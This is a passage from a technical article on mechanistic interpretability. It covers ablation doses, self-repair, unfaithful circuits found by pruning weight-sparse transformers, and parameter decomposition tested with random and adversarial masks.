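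The remedy would be hard to apply to ablation, which is supposed to leave the variable without any value. There may be no natural activation like that to use as a target, whereas a swap has a natural target because some inputs have the new values.

### Every ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues instead control the size of the intervention, using the dose from the first section, 2(m − v)/Δ, where v is the replacement value. The dose is 1 when v is the neuron's original activation, 0 when v is the midpoint m between its activations on two matched statements, and −1 when v is its activation on the partner statement.

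Standard ablations don't let researchers choose the dose. Zero ablation gives 2m/Δ, which depends on where the neuron's activations lie. Mean ablation has an average dose of zero if the dataset has equal numbers of true and false statements, but the dose for a single pair can be far from zero because the formula divides by Δ, the difference between the pair's two activations. If a neuron's activation is 4.1 on a true statement and 3.9 on its partner, and its mean over the dataset is 4.5, the dose on the true statement is 5. In the experiments, mean ablation reached doses as large as 5.1 in either direction.

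An intervention can have a large dose but move the activation only slightly. In this example, the activation moves by 0.4, to a value that may be normal for other statements. The dose measures the intervention relative to the contrast between two particular prompts, so "outside the natural range" here means outside the range for that pair.

A dose can be nonzero even when the neuron no longer carries information about the input. In the first section's example, zero ablation gave a dose of −2 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. The neuron now outputs zero for both statements, so it no longer distinguishes them. Both doses push the verdict towards "false", which Li and Janson call spoofing.

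With resampling, the dose varies from donor to donor. If half the donors come from each class, the dose is near 1 for about half of them and near −1 for the rest. The average dose is close to the neutral point, but few individual runs have a dose near it. The measured variance ranged from 1.35 to 2.48 across neurons.

### Raising the dose step by step

In each of four language models, Ahmad and colleagues found one or two *core* neurons that account for 53 to 57 per cent of the model's preference for the right verdict. They set these neurons to a series of doses and measured how much other parts of the model contributed to the verdict at each one. The parts were single neurons or single directions in the output of a head or MLP block. Within the natural range, their prediction for each part is a straight line:

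contribution = baseline + γ × dose

Of the 81 parts, 68 responded to the dose. Of those, 52 had a negative slope γ, meaning they opposed the core's signal, and 16 had a positive slope.

To test the lines, the researchers fitted them at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5. The predictions accounted for 65 to 91 per cent of the variation, depending on the model. This shows that the response is smooth, but not that it is exactly straight. Interpolating between the nearest measured doses left about a quarter as much squared error as the lines did.

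Only 10 of the 68 parts continued to follow their linear trends at doses beyond −1, so a slope measured at natural doses usually overstates the effect of a larger intervention. Of the 53 parts whose contribution changed sign, 32 did so only beyond −1, and those reversals are weaker evidence about how the model normally works.

Three of the models had two core neurons. Ahmad and colleagues report that changing both shifted other parts of the model more than changing either alone, and at low doses the shift was larger than the sum of the two separate shifts. They attribute this to the unchanged neuron still supplying part of the signal when only one is changed.

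Even when two neurons are set to natural values, their joint effect can be larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects, depending on the model. In Mistral, the joint shift exceeded the sum at doses of −1 and −3, though −3 is outside the natural range. In Gemma, it was smaller than the sum at both doses. At −1, the average shift was 0.43 for both neurons together, compared with 0.34 and 0.13 separately, which add up to 0.47. At −3, the joint shift was 0.74 and the sum was 0.94.

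### Self-repair as a rival explanation

*Self-repair* is the apparent tendency of other components to compensate when a researcher ablates one. GPT-2 small's backup heads are the standard example, and they explain why ablating them together with the name mover heads does more damage than the separate ablations add up to. Off-distribution activations could produce the same pattern if later layers work normally with a few unusual inputs but fail with many. A joint effect larger than the sum therefore doesn't show whether self-repair or off-distribution activations caused it.

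To find backups, Gong and colleagues rank heads by how much their effects grow once the name movers are removed. Comparing effects before and after the removal is essential because, as they prove, a backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activations, gradients and single-ablation effects in the intact model. In GPT-2 small, the best method that used only the intact model ranked known backups above other heads in 67 per cent of comparisons. Measuring effects only after the removal gave at most 77 per cent, compared with the 94 per cent reported earlier for ranking by growth in effect.

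The researchers also removed the name movers while fixing the outputs of the heads with the largest growth to their values from the intact run. The model's preference for the right name fell sharply, so the changes in those heads' outputs had been maintaining it. General damage to the network wouldn't explain this. Removing other heads with a similar total displacement also didn't expose the backups, as an earlier section described.

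Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant until the name movers fail, but Ahmad and colleagues think most of them are active all along. Suppose a core component adds 4 to a logit and a later one always subtracts half of that, so together they add 2. Removing the core component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 2 instead of 4. The later component appears to have compensated, but it still subtracts half of the core component's output, which is now zero.

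A single ablation can't distinguish these accounts, but a series of doses can, because each predicts a different response:

| Cause | Expected response as the dose falls from 1 |
|---|---|
| A component that always opposes the core | Changes in proportion from the smallest step |
| A dormant backup | Stays flat, then rises once enough of the signal has gone |
| Damage from unnatural values of the core | Appears mainly once the dose leaves the natural range |

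The mostly smooth responses between 1 and −1 favour constant opposition over a switch, and they are hard to attribute to unnatural values of the core neurons. They don't rule out every off-distribution effect, because a core neuron's value can be natural but inconsistent with the retained components, and the resulting disturbance could also grow in proportion to the dose.

Ahmad and colleagues found further support in the weights. A later part tended to respond more steeply when the directions it reads from more closely matched the direction a core neuron writes in. The rank correlation was between 0.55 and 0.82 in each model. They could compute the match without running the model, so the response reflects existing connections and not only the disturbance. But the match predicted a part's contribution in the intact model about as well as it predicted the slope of its response.

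In GPT-2 small, they applied the same test to two of the three name movers. The responses of five of the seven backup heads they could test followed a line with a negative slope, and the other two heads barely responded. One of the two negative name movers had a curved response. When they also set the other negative name mover to its matched dose, the curve became almost straight, and a linear fit accounted for 97 per cent of the variation, up from 41 per cent. The curvature had come from this previously uncontrolled component, which lies between the name movers and the head.

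These results don't settle the dispute about backups. Gong and colleagues removed all three name movers, while Ahmad and colleagues swapped two and left the third alone. A head that barely responds to the smaller, natural change might still become active after the larger one. Ahmad and colleagues accept that such a head would contradict their account.

### Neither method has reached large sets

Grant and colleagues altered activations at one layer, and Ahmad and colleagues set the dose of at most two core neurons in the larger models. Neither study ablated hundreds of components together, so their results can't show how far a typical circuit test moves the network's activations, or what share of the resulting damage comes from that movement.

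Both methods could extend to larger sets. Researchers could ablate a circuit's complement and compute the earth mover's distance at each later layer, with natural activations as the baseline. The same measurement would show whether a control set disturbs the network as much as the circuit does. They could also choose a matched donor and move every ablated component gradually from its original activation towards the donor's. (Parameter decomposition, which a later section covers, uses partial ablations of many components during training.)

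Changing activations gradually would have its own problem when many components are changed at once, because the midpoint between two activation vectors may be unlike anything the network produces. For example, if the activations lie on a circle, the midpoint between two opposite points is the centre, which is not on the circle. This is less of a problem for a single neuron, because the midpoint between two of its activations is often a value it takes on other inputs.

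### Replacement values from a learned model of activations

Several 2026 projects learn which activations are natural and keep interventions close to those activations. They do this for *steering*, which means changing activations to influence what a model does.

*The Shape of Beliefs* steered a model between predictions that should follow normal distributions with different means. Moving activations in a straight line pushed the predictions away from any normal distribution, while following a curve fitted to natural activations kept them much closer to one. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) also moved activations along a fitted surface. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) learned such a surface with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress activations and reconstruct them.

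Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, make fewer assumptions about the shape. They trained a diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators, on a billion activations from the residual stream of Llama models. During training, they mixed each activation with random noise:

noisy activation = (1 − t) × activation + t × noise

The diffusion model learned to remove noise mixed into activations. To correct a steered activation, the researchers mix it with noise at t = 0.5 and use the diffusion model to remove the noise in 20 steps. Adding more noise allows a larger correction but preserves less of the original activation. At the same steering strength, the corrected activations led to more fluent text than the uncorrected ones.

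The generated activations are close to natural ones but distinguishable from them. For Llama 1B, the Fréchet distance, another measure of the gap between two collections, was 0.53 between natural activations and those from the largest diffusion model, 0.22 between two natural samples, and 1.99 between natural activations and a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. For Llama 8B, the three figures were 5.93, 2.60 and 6.91. When Luo and colleagues replaced Llama 8B's activations with versions the diffusion model had corrected from noise, the language model's loss rose by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for the autoencoder's reconstructions.

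None of these projects uses its model to supply values for ablation, and apparently no published study does. Drawing a random activation from the diffusion model would add little, because a random donor already supplies a real one. The sample would also be inconsistent with the retained components as often as the donor's activation is.

A more useful model would generate replacement values that fit the retained components. But those components often carry much of the same information as the ablated ones, so values that fit them would tend to restore what the researcher wanted to remove. Correcting the activation with the diffusion model after an ablation has the same drawback, because the model fills in missing details from what remains. A learned model could make the replacement more natural or less informative about the input, but it can't fully do both when components share information.

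Luo and colleagues' diffusion model treats each token position separately, and its main versions cover only one layer. A joint ablation usually spans many positions and layers, so researchers can't use these versions to check whether the replacement values are consistent with each other.

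## Pruned circuits that work for the wrong reasons

Damage from replacement values usually makes a circuit look worse than it is. But it can make a circuit look better than it is when an algorithm picks the circuit by how well the network performs with everything else ablated. The algorithm has an enormous number of possible sets to ablate, and it may select one whose side effects improve the answers. The remaining circuit can be small, readable and accurate, and still have little to do with how the full network works.

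### Networks with few connections

The best-documented case comes from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). To make networks easier to interpret, the OpenAI team trained small transformers to write Python code, fixing most of the weights at zero so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then looked for circuits for 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the quotation mark that closes a string.

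The circuits consist of *nodes*, which are components as small as a single number: one neuron's activation, for example, or one entry of a query, key or value vector. The pruning algorithm gives every node a trainable score between −1 and 1. It keeps the nodes with positive scores and sets the rest to their means over the pretraining data, with the same choice for every prompt and token. While the weights stay fixed, it adjusts the scores to minimise

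task loss + penalty × number of retained nodes

The pruned models were often badly calibrated, so Gao and colleagues also fitted a scale and a shift to the final logits. They say it is unclear whether this is justified in general.

One circuit determines whether a Python list should end with one closing bracket or two. Its core has 6 nodes with 283 connections to the rest of the network, and a fuller version adds 59 nodes and 1,217 connections. For simple tasks like this one, the smallest circuit that reached a target loss had about a sixteenth as many edges as the equivalent circuit in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss.

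The pruned models reach the target loss with every other node at its mean, which is evidence that the circuits are sufficient. Ablating only a circuit ruins performance on the task, which suggests that the circuit is also necessary. The team also used the bracket circuit to predict mistakes in the unpruned model. One node in the circuit represents nesting depth by averaging a signal over the whole text, so a very long list should dilute the signal. As predicted, long nested lists made the full model close one bracket instead of two, and ordinary models of similar capability made the same mistake. This test ablated no nodes, so pruning can't have produced the result.

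Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect test. In early trials, circuits performed much worse when ablated nodes were given values from other pretraining text instead of their means. But they thought mean ablation was unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is, since pushing a network off-distribution should harm its performance much more often than it helps. That is reasonable for nodes chosen without regard to the loss, but a search that minimises the loss favours the exceptions, where going off-distribution improves performance.

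### A nonsense task with a small circuit

Three months later, Jacob Drori repeated the work in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), using one ordinary and three sparse models. Each had two layers and between 0.5 and 1.4 million nonzero weights, and was trained on simple stories. The three tasks were to choose the pronoun that matches a name ("when leo ran to the beach, he"), choose between "him" and "her" in a simplified version of the name task, and end a sentence with a full stop or a question mark.

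The main finding mostly held up. On the first two tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the ordinary model at the same loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

Setting excluded nodes to zero usually gave much smaller circuits than setting them to their means, so Drori used zeros for the remaining tests. The pronoun task, for example, needed about 10 nodes with zeros and about 100 with means. A commenter had generally found the opposite, as had the study of faster inference cited in the first section. One possible reason for the difference is that the models Drori tested normally set many activations to exactly zero, so zero is an ordinary value for many nodes. Zeros also tend to shrink the residual stream more than means do, and a search can exploit that, as described below.

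Drori then replaced the right answers with nonsense. The model had to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, as in "when rita went to the woods, when". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, equivalent to giving the nonsense answer a probability of about 95 per cent. The algorithm left the weights unchanged and produced this behaviour only by choosing which nodes to set to zero.

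The nonsense task needed about three times as many nodes as the real one, so circuit size is still some evidence of whether a network already performs a task. But 30 nodes is a small circuit by the usual standards, and without the comparison it would look like a success. The algorithm has a great deal of freedom in choosing nodes, since there are more than 10⁸⁷ ways to choose 30 from 10,000.

Mean ablation, like zero ablation, can produce circuits that work for the wrong reasons. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Siyu Zhang, 2026) used mean ablation and learned masks to search vision transformers for circuits that could each tell one class of image from all others. As a control, the search had to make the network assign images of an unrelated class to the target class. The resulting circuits kept 19.0 per cent of the nodes and followed this false rule with 92.9 per cent accuracy on new images. With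 random labels, accuracy was 52.5 per cent, which confirms that memorisation could not raise accuracy on the new images.

The models in the stories experiment already represented whether a name is male or female, and the image models already represented the unrelated class. Pruning only had to connect this information to a different answer. A low task loss therefore shows that the network contains the information and that some subset of the network can use it, but the full network may use it differently.

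Drori cites earlier work in which networks with random weights performed well on vision tasks through masking alone. One reader objected that this was just the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that large random networks contain small subnetworks that can be trained to perform well. The reader argued that finding a usable screw in a heap of scrap metal doesn't show that a screw's shape is unrelated to its purpose. The reader withdrew the objection after Drori pointed out that lottery ticket subnetworks are trained, whereas the masked random networks were not.

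### What changes inside the network

For the ordinary pronoun task, one of the full model's attention heads attends mainly to the name. The pruned circuit keeps that head but none of its queries or keys, so every attention score is equal and the head attends equally to all earlier tokens. The circuit still works because the retained value nodes respond strongly to names and barely to other words. Averaging over seven tokens, for example, leaves a seventh of the name's signal and almost nothing else.

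The circuit therefore gives the right answer without the step the full model uses to find the name. Mean ablation would not necessarily have prevented this, because if every token receives the same average query and key, the attention scores are again equal.

Some retained nodes also behaved differently after pruning. Drori gives three examples:

| Node | In the full model | In the pruned model |
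|---|---|---|
| First layer, name task | Positive on male names | Negative on female names |
| Second-layer attention output, name task | At the last word, unaffected by the first name | Indicates whether the first name is female and lowers the logit of "him" |
| Second-layer MLP output, punctuation task | Does not distinguish questions at the last word | Indicates a question and lowers the logit of the question mark |

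The first example is the weakest. Suppose the node's activation is 2 on male names and 0 on female ones. If pruning removes an input that adds 2 on every name, the activations become 0 and −2. The gap between male and female names is still 2, and later layers may depend only on that gap. The other two examples are stronger because, after pruning, those nodes contribute to the answer using information that they don't carry at that position in the full model.

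Drori also ranked the nodes of the full model by how much ablating each one raised the loss, and checked how many of the top 20 or so were in each circuit. Every circuit scored poorly. But many of the missing nodes were active on nearly all inputs in ways that made no obvious sense. Drori suspects that they mainly keep activations on-distribution, much as a constant would. That can't be the whole explanation, because mean ablation would preserve a true constant, and these nodes mattered under mean ablation too.

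Gao and colleagues avoided some of these problems by checking individual claims in the full model. In the circuit for quotation marks, one query node seemed to be constant. Fixing it at a constant across all the pretraining data raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set it to zero. This check changes only one node, so there is no large set of ablated nodes that could compensate for a mistake.

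### Prompts that separate two rules

In the simplified name task, the right pronoun refers to the first name, as in "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her". Drori pruned using only prompts in which one name was male and the other female. On these prompts, matching the first name's gender gives the same answer as choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The two rules disagree when both names have the same gender. After "when leo went to the shop, peter urged", the first rule gives "him" and the second gives "her".

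The sparse model tested here was right 89 per cent of the time when the genders differed and 81 per cent when they were the same, so it can't have relied mainly on the second rule. Drori ran the pruning algorithm 100 times with different starting scores and data orders, and 77 runs reached a loss below 0.15. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, as expected from the second rule. Others did well on these prompts, even though the model, task and settings were the same.

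The full model may still contain a weak version of the second rule, which would fit its lower accuracy on same-gender prompts. Pruning could then have isolated a real but minor mechanism. A circuit that relies on that mechanism alone still misrepresents how the model usually chooses. Adding same-gender prompts to the pruning data would expose this particular mistake, but a researcher has to think of the alternative rule first.

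Zhang likewise found that the search could produce different circuits. Two runs with the images in the same order gave circuits of similar size, but only 65 per cent of the nodes in either circuit were in both. Similar sizes and scores are therefore no evidence that two runs have found the same mechanism.

### Amplification by the final normalisation

As in the worked example, removing nodes reduces the residual stream's norm, and normalisation then scales up whatever remains. Drori measured this norm just before the final normalisation and found it was smaller in the pruned models.

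When pruning shrinks the residual stream, a few small contributions can be enough to produce the right answer, because normalisation scales up whatever remains. If pruning cuts the stream to a twentieth of its length, a contribution to the right answer only needs to be a twentieth of its original size to give the same signal after normalisation.

To prevent this amplification, Drori froze the normalisation scales at their values from the unablated run. Circuits then had to be much larger to reach a given loss, so the earlier ones had been small in large part because of the amplification.

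But freezing the scales didn't reliably lead to the right rule. The circuits did better on same-gender prompts than before in the model with a residual stream of 3,072 entries, but worse in the model with 1,024. Drori tuned the pruning settings once for each model and task, then used them in all 100 runs, so an unlucky choice of settings could have affected every run. The results show that amplification helps make circuits small, but not that it causes the search to choose the wrong rule.

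Zhang found a similar dependence in image models. Freezing the scales lowered the accuracy of circuits trained with ordinary normalisation by 22.6 percentage points. Using frozen scales during the search caused another problem. Mean values sometimes made the stream much larger than normal, so dividing by the original scale produced numbers too large for the computer to handle, and nine searches ended with no nodes.

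Zhang's solution was to divide by whichever is larger, the original scale or the current one:

scale used = max(original scale, current scale)

This prevents amplification but still lets normalisation shrink a stream that has become too large. However, the circuit is no longer self-contained, because each normalisation step uses a number from the full model's run on the same input. That number could carry a little information about the input. Gao and colleagues' fitted logit scale could also amplify a weak signal, even if the normalisation were frozen.

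### Selecting errors that cancel

A commenter on Drori's post described a more general way for a search to succeed, by excluding nodes whose ablations change the output in opposite directions, so that the errors offset one another. With many nodes to choose from, the commenter argued, "you can get basically any end result you want with very few nodes."

Suppose that ablating any of 20 nodes raises or lowers the right answer's logit by up to 1, and that these effects add. The nodes form just over a million subsets, whose total effects all lie between −20 and 20. Unless the effects are unusually regular, some subset will come very close to almost any modest total. Ablating nodes at random would rarely produce the total needed for a good score, but an algorithm guided by the loss can work towards it.

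The nodes here may do unrelated things, and the search selects them because the errors from ablating them add up to a useful total. In example B, by contrast, the components already cancelled each other out in the intact network.

The errors have to offset one another across all the prompts in the task, but this doesn't limit the search much when the task is simple. The pronoun task uses ten names, two answers and a single sentence pattern, so a combination of errors that works for one male name may work for all the male names. New prompts with the same pattern would repeat the errors and give the circuit another good score. The same-gender prompts were more revealing because they changed the relation between the names.

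The commenter had seen similar results when pruning networks divided up by parameter decomposition, but gave no measurements. Drori's tests don't isolate cancellation either. The attention node that starts to respond to the first name after pruning may do so because the ablated nodes had offset that response in the full model, but the change in attention could also explain it. The commenter proposed varying which of the excluded nodes are ablated, to keep the search from relying on one convenient set of errors. The next section covers this approach.

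### Circuits found with stricter rules

One way to restrict the search is to reward agreement with the full model instead of correct answers. The nonsense circuit would then score badly, because the full model doesn't continue those sentences with "is" or "when". Zhang adopted this target after finding that circuits trained on the correct labels could outperform the full model. In one case, a circuit separated its class from the others with 90.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.6 per cent for the full model.

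A circuit can match the full model's outputs without using the same internal steps, so Zhang also tested whether the circuits identified connections that mattered outside the ablation experiment. Zhang first deleted 70 per cent of an image classifier's weights without retraining it. For each of 100 classes, Zhang then put back a sample of the deleted weights that connected nodes in that class's circuit. This reversed 93 per cent of the total drop in the log-probability of the right classes. Putting back the same number of weights elsewhere reversed at most 42 per cent. For the American alligator class, the deletion cut accuracy from 92 to 48 per cent, and putting back the sampled circuit weights returned it to 92 per cent.

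Zhang's circuits were trained to match the model's own decisions, with amplification blocked. The result is good evidence that a learned mask can locate connections a network depends on, but it doesn't show what each node does. The circuits were also large, containing about 15 per cent of the model's 74,160 nodes.

Drori tested very small models on three tasks, mostly with zero ablation, and inspected only some of the circuits closely. Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed, which leaves open whether training with sparse weights makes networks easier to understand. Sparse models could still have smaller circuits than ordinary ones, since the flaw may have made the circuits in both look equally small.

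Results from the image models suggest that blocking amplification may not affect dense and sparse models equally. Freezing the scales lowered the accuracy of circuits by 22.6 points in the intact model, but by only 11.3 points in a model with 90 per cent of its weights removed. If the same were true of language models, blocking amplification would enlarge circuits more in ordinary models than in sparse ones, which would strengthen the case for sparse training. But Zhang removed weights from networks already trained with all of them, and with amplification blocked, the pruned networks had slightly larger circuits than the intact one. No one has yet tested whether networks trained with sparse weights from the start keep their advantage under a stricter search.

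## Requiring every combination of ablations to work: parameter decomposition

The pruning algorithms in the previous section only had to find one set of ablations with a good score. *Parameter decomposition* has a stricter requirement. It divides a network's weights into thousands of pieces, most of which should be irrelevant on any given input, and the output must stay the same when a researcher ablates any combination of the irrelevant pieces.

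### Cutting a weight matrix into pieces

The simplest kind of weight matrix, a *rank-one* matrix, has one reading direction v and one writing direction u. It measures how far the incoming vector x points along v, and writes that multiple of u:

output of a piece = (v · x) u

Every matrix can be written as a sum of such pieces in infinitely many ways. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, allow more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, because a network can store more features than it has dimensions. One of their toy networks compresses five features into two numbers. They gave the method 20 pieces. Five came to match the features, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing.

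Deleting a piece of the weights is the same as zero-ablating what it writes, so parameter decomposition still uses a replacement value, although Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) say in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that working with weights avoids the need to choose one for activations. Researchers usually start with fixed components and look for a harmless value, whereas this method fixes the value at zero and uses training to find pieces that can be zeroed without harm. The original network's weights never change, so it doesn't learn to tolerate ablation as a network trained with dropout does.

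### Two pieces that cancel

Suppose that on some input, piece A adds 3 to a logit and piece B subtracts 3.

| Pieces left on | Change in the logit |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0 |
| Neither | 0 |
| A only | +3 |
| B only | −3 |

A test that switches off all the supposedly unimportant pieces at once checks only the second row, so it could classify both A and B as unimportant. The stricter criterion requires *every* set of pieces that includes the important ones to reproduce the output. The last two rows violate it, so A and B both count as important on this input.

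*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025), the first paper on the method, also uses the criterion to rule out invented explanations. Someone could build a separate expert network for each task without looking at the original network's weights, then add one more piece, equal to the original weights minus all the experts, so that the pieces sum to the original weights. Each task needs only its own expert, so these pieces would perfectly pass a test that turns off all the unneeded pieces at once, even though they have nothing to do with how the original network works.

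To illustrate the trick with a single weight, suppose a weight of 2 is split into pieces of 2, 2 and −2. The first piece is labeled important on half the inputs, the second on the other half, and the third on none. Keeping only the important piece always gives the correct value of 2. But keeping the first two gives 4, and keeping the first and third gives 0, so the split fails the stricter criterion.

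The criterion also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of pieces explains the output on one input and a second set explains the output on another, the union of the two sets must work on both inputs, because it contains everything important for each.

This requirement handles redundant pieces less naturally. In the first section's example, C fires if either A or B does. Every set that contains A works, so A can count as important and B as unimportant, but the opposite labelling is just as valid. Removing an important piece therefore doesn't always change the output. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey make a similar point about self-repair.

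### Importance values and masks

A separate network gives each piece an importance value g between 0 and 1 at every token position. The method then multiplies the piece by a mask:

m = g + (1 − g) × r

r can be any number from 0 to 1. A piece with g = 1 always stays fully on, a piece with g = 0.6 can lose at most 40 per cent of its strength, and a piece with g = 0 can take any strength from nothing to full. Ideally, the output would stay the same for every choice of r.

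Training adjusts the pieces and the importance network together. The main loss term is the *reconstruction loss*, the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the masked model's. A second term penalises importance, since otherwise training could make every piece important and match the full model perfectly. The 2026 version adds a penalty for pieces that are important too often, because one piece can combine two unrelated jobs. It also tracks any difference between the original weights and the sum of the pieces. This difference always has an importance of zero, so the masks can remove it.

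In the 2026 version, the importance network takes activations from every layer as input. In principle it could compute the answer and select pieces that produce it, which would leak information about the input into the ablated model. Varying r makes this strategy less useful, because the output also has to stay the same when the masks restore some or all of the other pieces.

### From gradients to random masks to an adversary

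No one can check every combination. In the language model described below, a typical position has almost 9,800 unimportant pieces, so there are about 10^2,940 ways to choose which ones to ablate, not counting partial ablations.

The first version of parameter decomposition, from January 2025, therefore didn't test combinations of ablations during training. Braun and colleagues estimated each component's effect from gradients, kept the k components with the largest estimates, and trained those to reproduce the network's output. Afterwards they checked random combinations in a toy model. Each component needed as much memory as the whole network, and the results depended heavily on the choice of k.

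In June 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey switched to rank-one pieces and drew r at random, so every combination had some chance of coming up in training. In four toy networks with known mechanisms, the pieces pointed almost exactly in the right directions, and their average lengths were within about 3 per cent of correct, whereas the first version had made them about 10 per cent too short.

The 2026 version keeps the random masks but gives equal weight to masks chosen by an *adversary*, a second optimiser that searches for the masks with the highest reconstruction loss. It repeatedly calculates how the loss would change with each r and moves every r in the direction that raises the loss.

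### What random masks miss

Suppose 1,000 unimportant pieces all affect one logit. Half of them raise it by 0.1 and half lower it by 0.1, so their effects cancel. Random masks change the logit by 0 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.9. Removing only the 500 pieces that lower the logit would raise it by 50. Random sampling would never produce a change that large, which is more than 50 standard deviations from the mean, so the average loss would hardly reflect it.

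When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition without the adversary, an adversary applied afterwards could find masks that made the predictions worse than random guessing.

However, giving the adversary complete freedom would make the test too strict. In a network that stores many circuits in few dimensions, the circuits not in use still interfere slightly with the output. On any one input, some push a logit up and others push it down. By removing only those that push it down, the adversary could leave enough upward interference to change the answer, even though the network wasn't using any of these circuits.

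For this reason, when the researchers evaluate a decomposition, the adversary has to keep each piece's r the same across a whole batch of inputs. In the example, if each piece's effect changes sign at random from input to input, the best single set of masks for 128 inputs raises the logit by only about 3.5 on average, instead of 50. If each piece pushes in the same direction on every input, the logit still rises by 50. Sharing the masks therefore weakens attacks that exploit noise but not those that exploit a systematic flaw.

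Training uses an approximation that takes less compute. Each place in the batch has its own masks, which carry over to the next batch, so masks tuned to one text are soon applied to another. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a principled solution, because training could leave the adversary stuck at a weak attack. They start from fresh masks for every evaluation.

### A decomposed language model

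They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, trained on general text. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 pieces. After training, 9,972 of these were still live, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. An average of 205 pieces, about 2 per cent of the live ones, had an importance above zero at each token position.

| Pieces left on | Loss | Share of the original training needed to reach this loss |
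|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the leftover | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Each piece at its importance value | 2.99 | 9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The last column makes the damage look severe because late training improves a model only slightly. Random masks lower the typical probability of the correct token by 12 per cent, and switching off every piece with zero importance lowers it by 21 per cent. The 21 per cent drop is modest for removing 98 per cent of the live pieces, although the removed set is different at every position.

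The "unimportant" pieces still contribute something, since the loss is lower when random masks leave them half on than when they are completely off. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't train with these pieces completely off. They say that doing so would make the loss in that case almost perfect, but wouldn't show that the pieces captured more of the model's computation.

The method lets activations move off-distribution but searches for displacements that hardly affect the output, much like those in the behavioural null-space that Grant and colleagues describe. The mean squared error in the model's internal activations was 0.41 under random masks and 0.85 with each piece set to its importance value. Training directly to reduce this error lowered the random-mask figure only to 0.33.

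The adversary did far more damage than random masks:

| Adversarial steps | KL divergence from the full model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

At a divergence of 0.83, the masked model typically gives a token 44 per cent of the probability that the full model gives it. Guessing uniformly over the vocabulary of 50,277 tokens would give a divergence of about 8, so after 160 steps the adversary has made the predictions much worse than guessing, without removing anything the method had marked as fully important.

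This decomposition therefore doesn't satisfy the every-subset criterion. The divergence was still rising at 320 steps, so the worst case is unknown. The number of steps is also a poor measure of how rare the harmful combinations are. For longer attacks, Bushnaq and colleagues recommend making each step smaller, which lets the adversary tune its masks more finely.

### Six pieces or 150

The choice of masks makes a large difference when researchers look for the pieces behind a single prediction. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues kept the pieces fixed and searched twice for the smallest set that would still predict "her", once with all other pieces off and once with random and adversarial masks.

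| Probability of "her" | 6 pieces, found with the others off | 150 pieces, found with the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Other pieces off | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random masks | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Adversarial masks | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

Four of the six pieces carry to the next word the information that a princess is female, and two respond to the verb "lost". Together, the six also predict "her" after "The lady lost". But they don't suppress the parts of the model that favour other words, so the prediction collapses when the adversary restores some of those parts. Searching with random masks alone gave 14 pieces, which failed the adversarial test just as badly.

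The 150-piece set isn't a faithful copy of the model either. Turning off all the other pieces raises the probability of "her" from 0.586 to 1.000. Bushnaq and colleagues treat it as a warning sign when a small circuit outperforms the full model, and this larger set does so too. The search allowed this because it rewarded predicting the right word rather than matching the full model. Some of the 150 pieces may also be there mainly to resist the adversary.

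A second prompt, "< u , v", provides better evidence for adversarial masks. The full model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547, and removing a group of attention pieces in the second layer lowers this to 0.015. When the researchers removed the same group from the circuit, the probability stayed at about 1.000 with the other pieces off, but fell to 0.021 under adversarial masks. Of the two circuit tests, only the adversarial one showed that the model depends on these pieces. But adversarial masks tend to lower the probability anyway, so the close match between 0.015 and 0.021 may be partly a coincidence.

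On this prompt, one piece also seems to serve mainly to keep activations at their usual size. Removing all the other attention output pieces in the last layer's part of the circuit only lowered the probability from 0.547 to 0.498, but removing this one destroyed the prediction. The circuit has to include this piece because the replacement value here is zero. Mean ablation could have preserved its constant contribution without including it in the circuit.

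*Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the announcement of the paper, argues that these results cast doubt on most other methods for finding circuits, because those methods don't use an adversary. The objection applies to any search that tests only one joint ablation, but the evidence so far comes from a few prompts in one small model.

### How much robustness to require

Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a good decomposition has to work under every combination of ablations. If thousands of unused circuits each add a little noise, they all affect the output slightly, so a strictly complete explanation would have to include them. Leaving them out makes the explanation much shorter and hardly less accurate, except under ablations that almost no one would choose.

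They suggest requiring robustness only to the ablations someone might realistically perform. For example, a developer might remove the pieces important in texts about biology and expect the model to behave normally on everything else. No one tuned that set of pieces to the noise in other texts, so widespread damage would point to a real flaw in the decomposition.

This is a sensible standard for editing a model, but it doesn't establish whether surviving 20 adversarial steps is enough. A more relevant test would switch on pieces that are important for *other* inputs, since merging explanations produces those combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues propose focusing future adversaries on such combinations, and say it is unclear whether the present decomposition is robust enough for merging.

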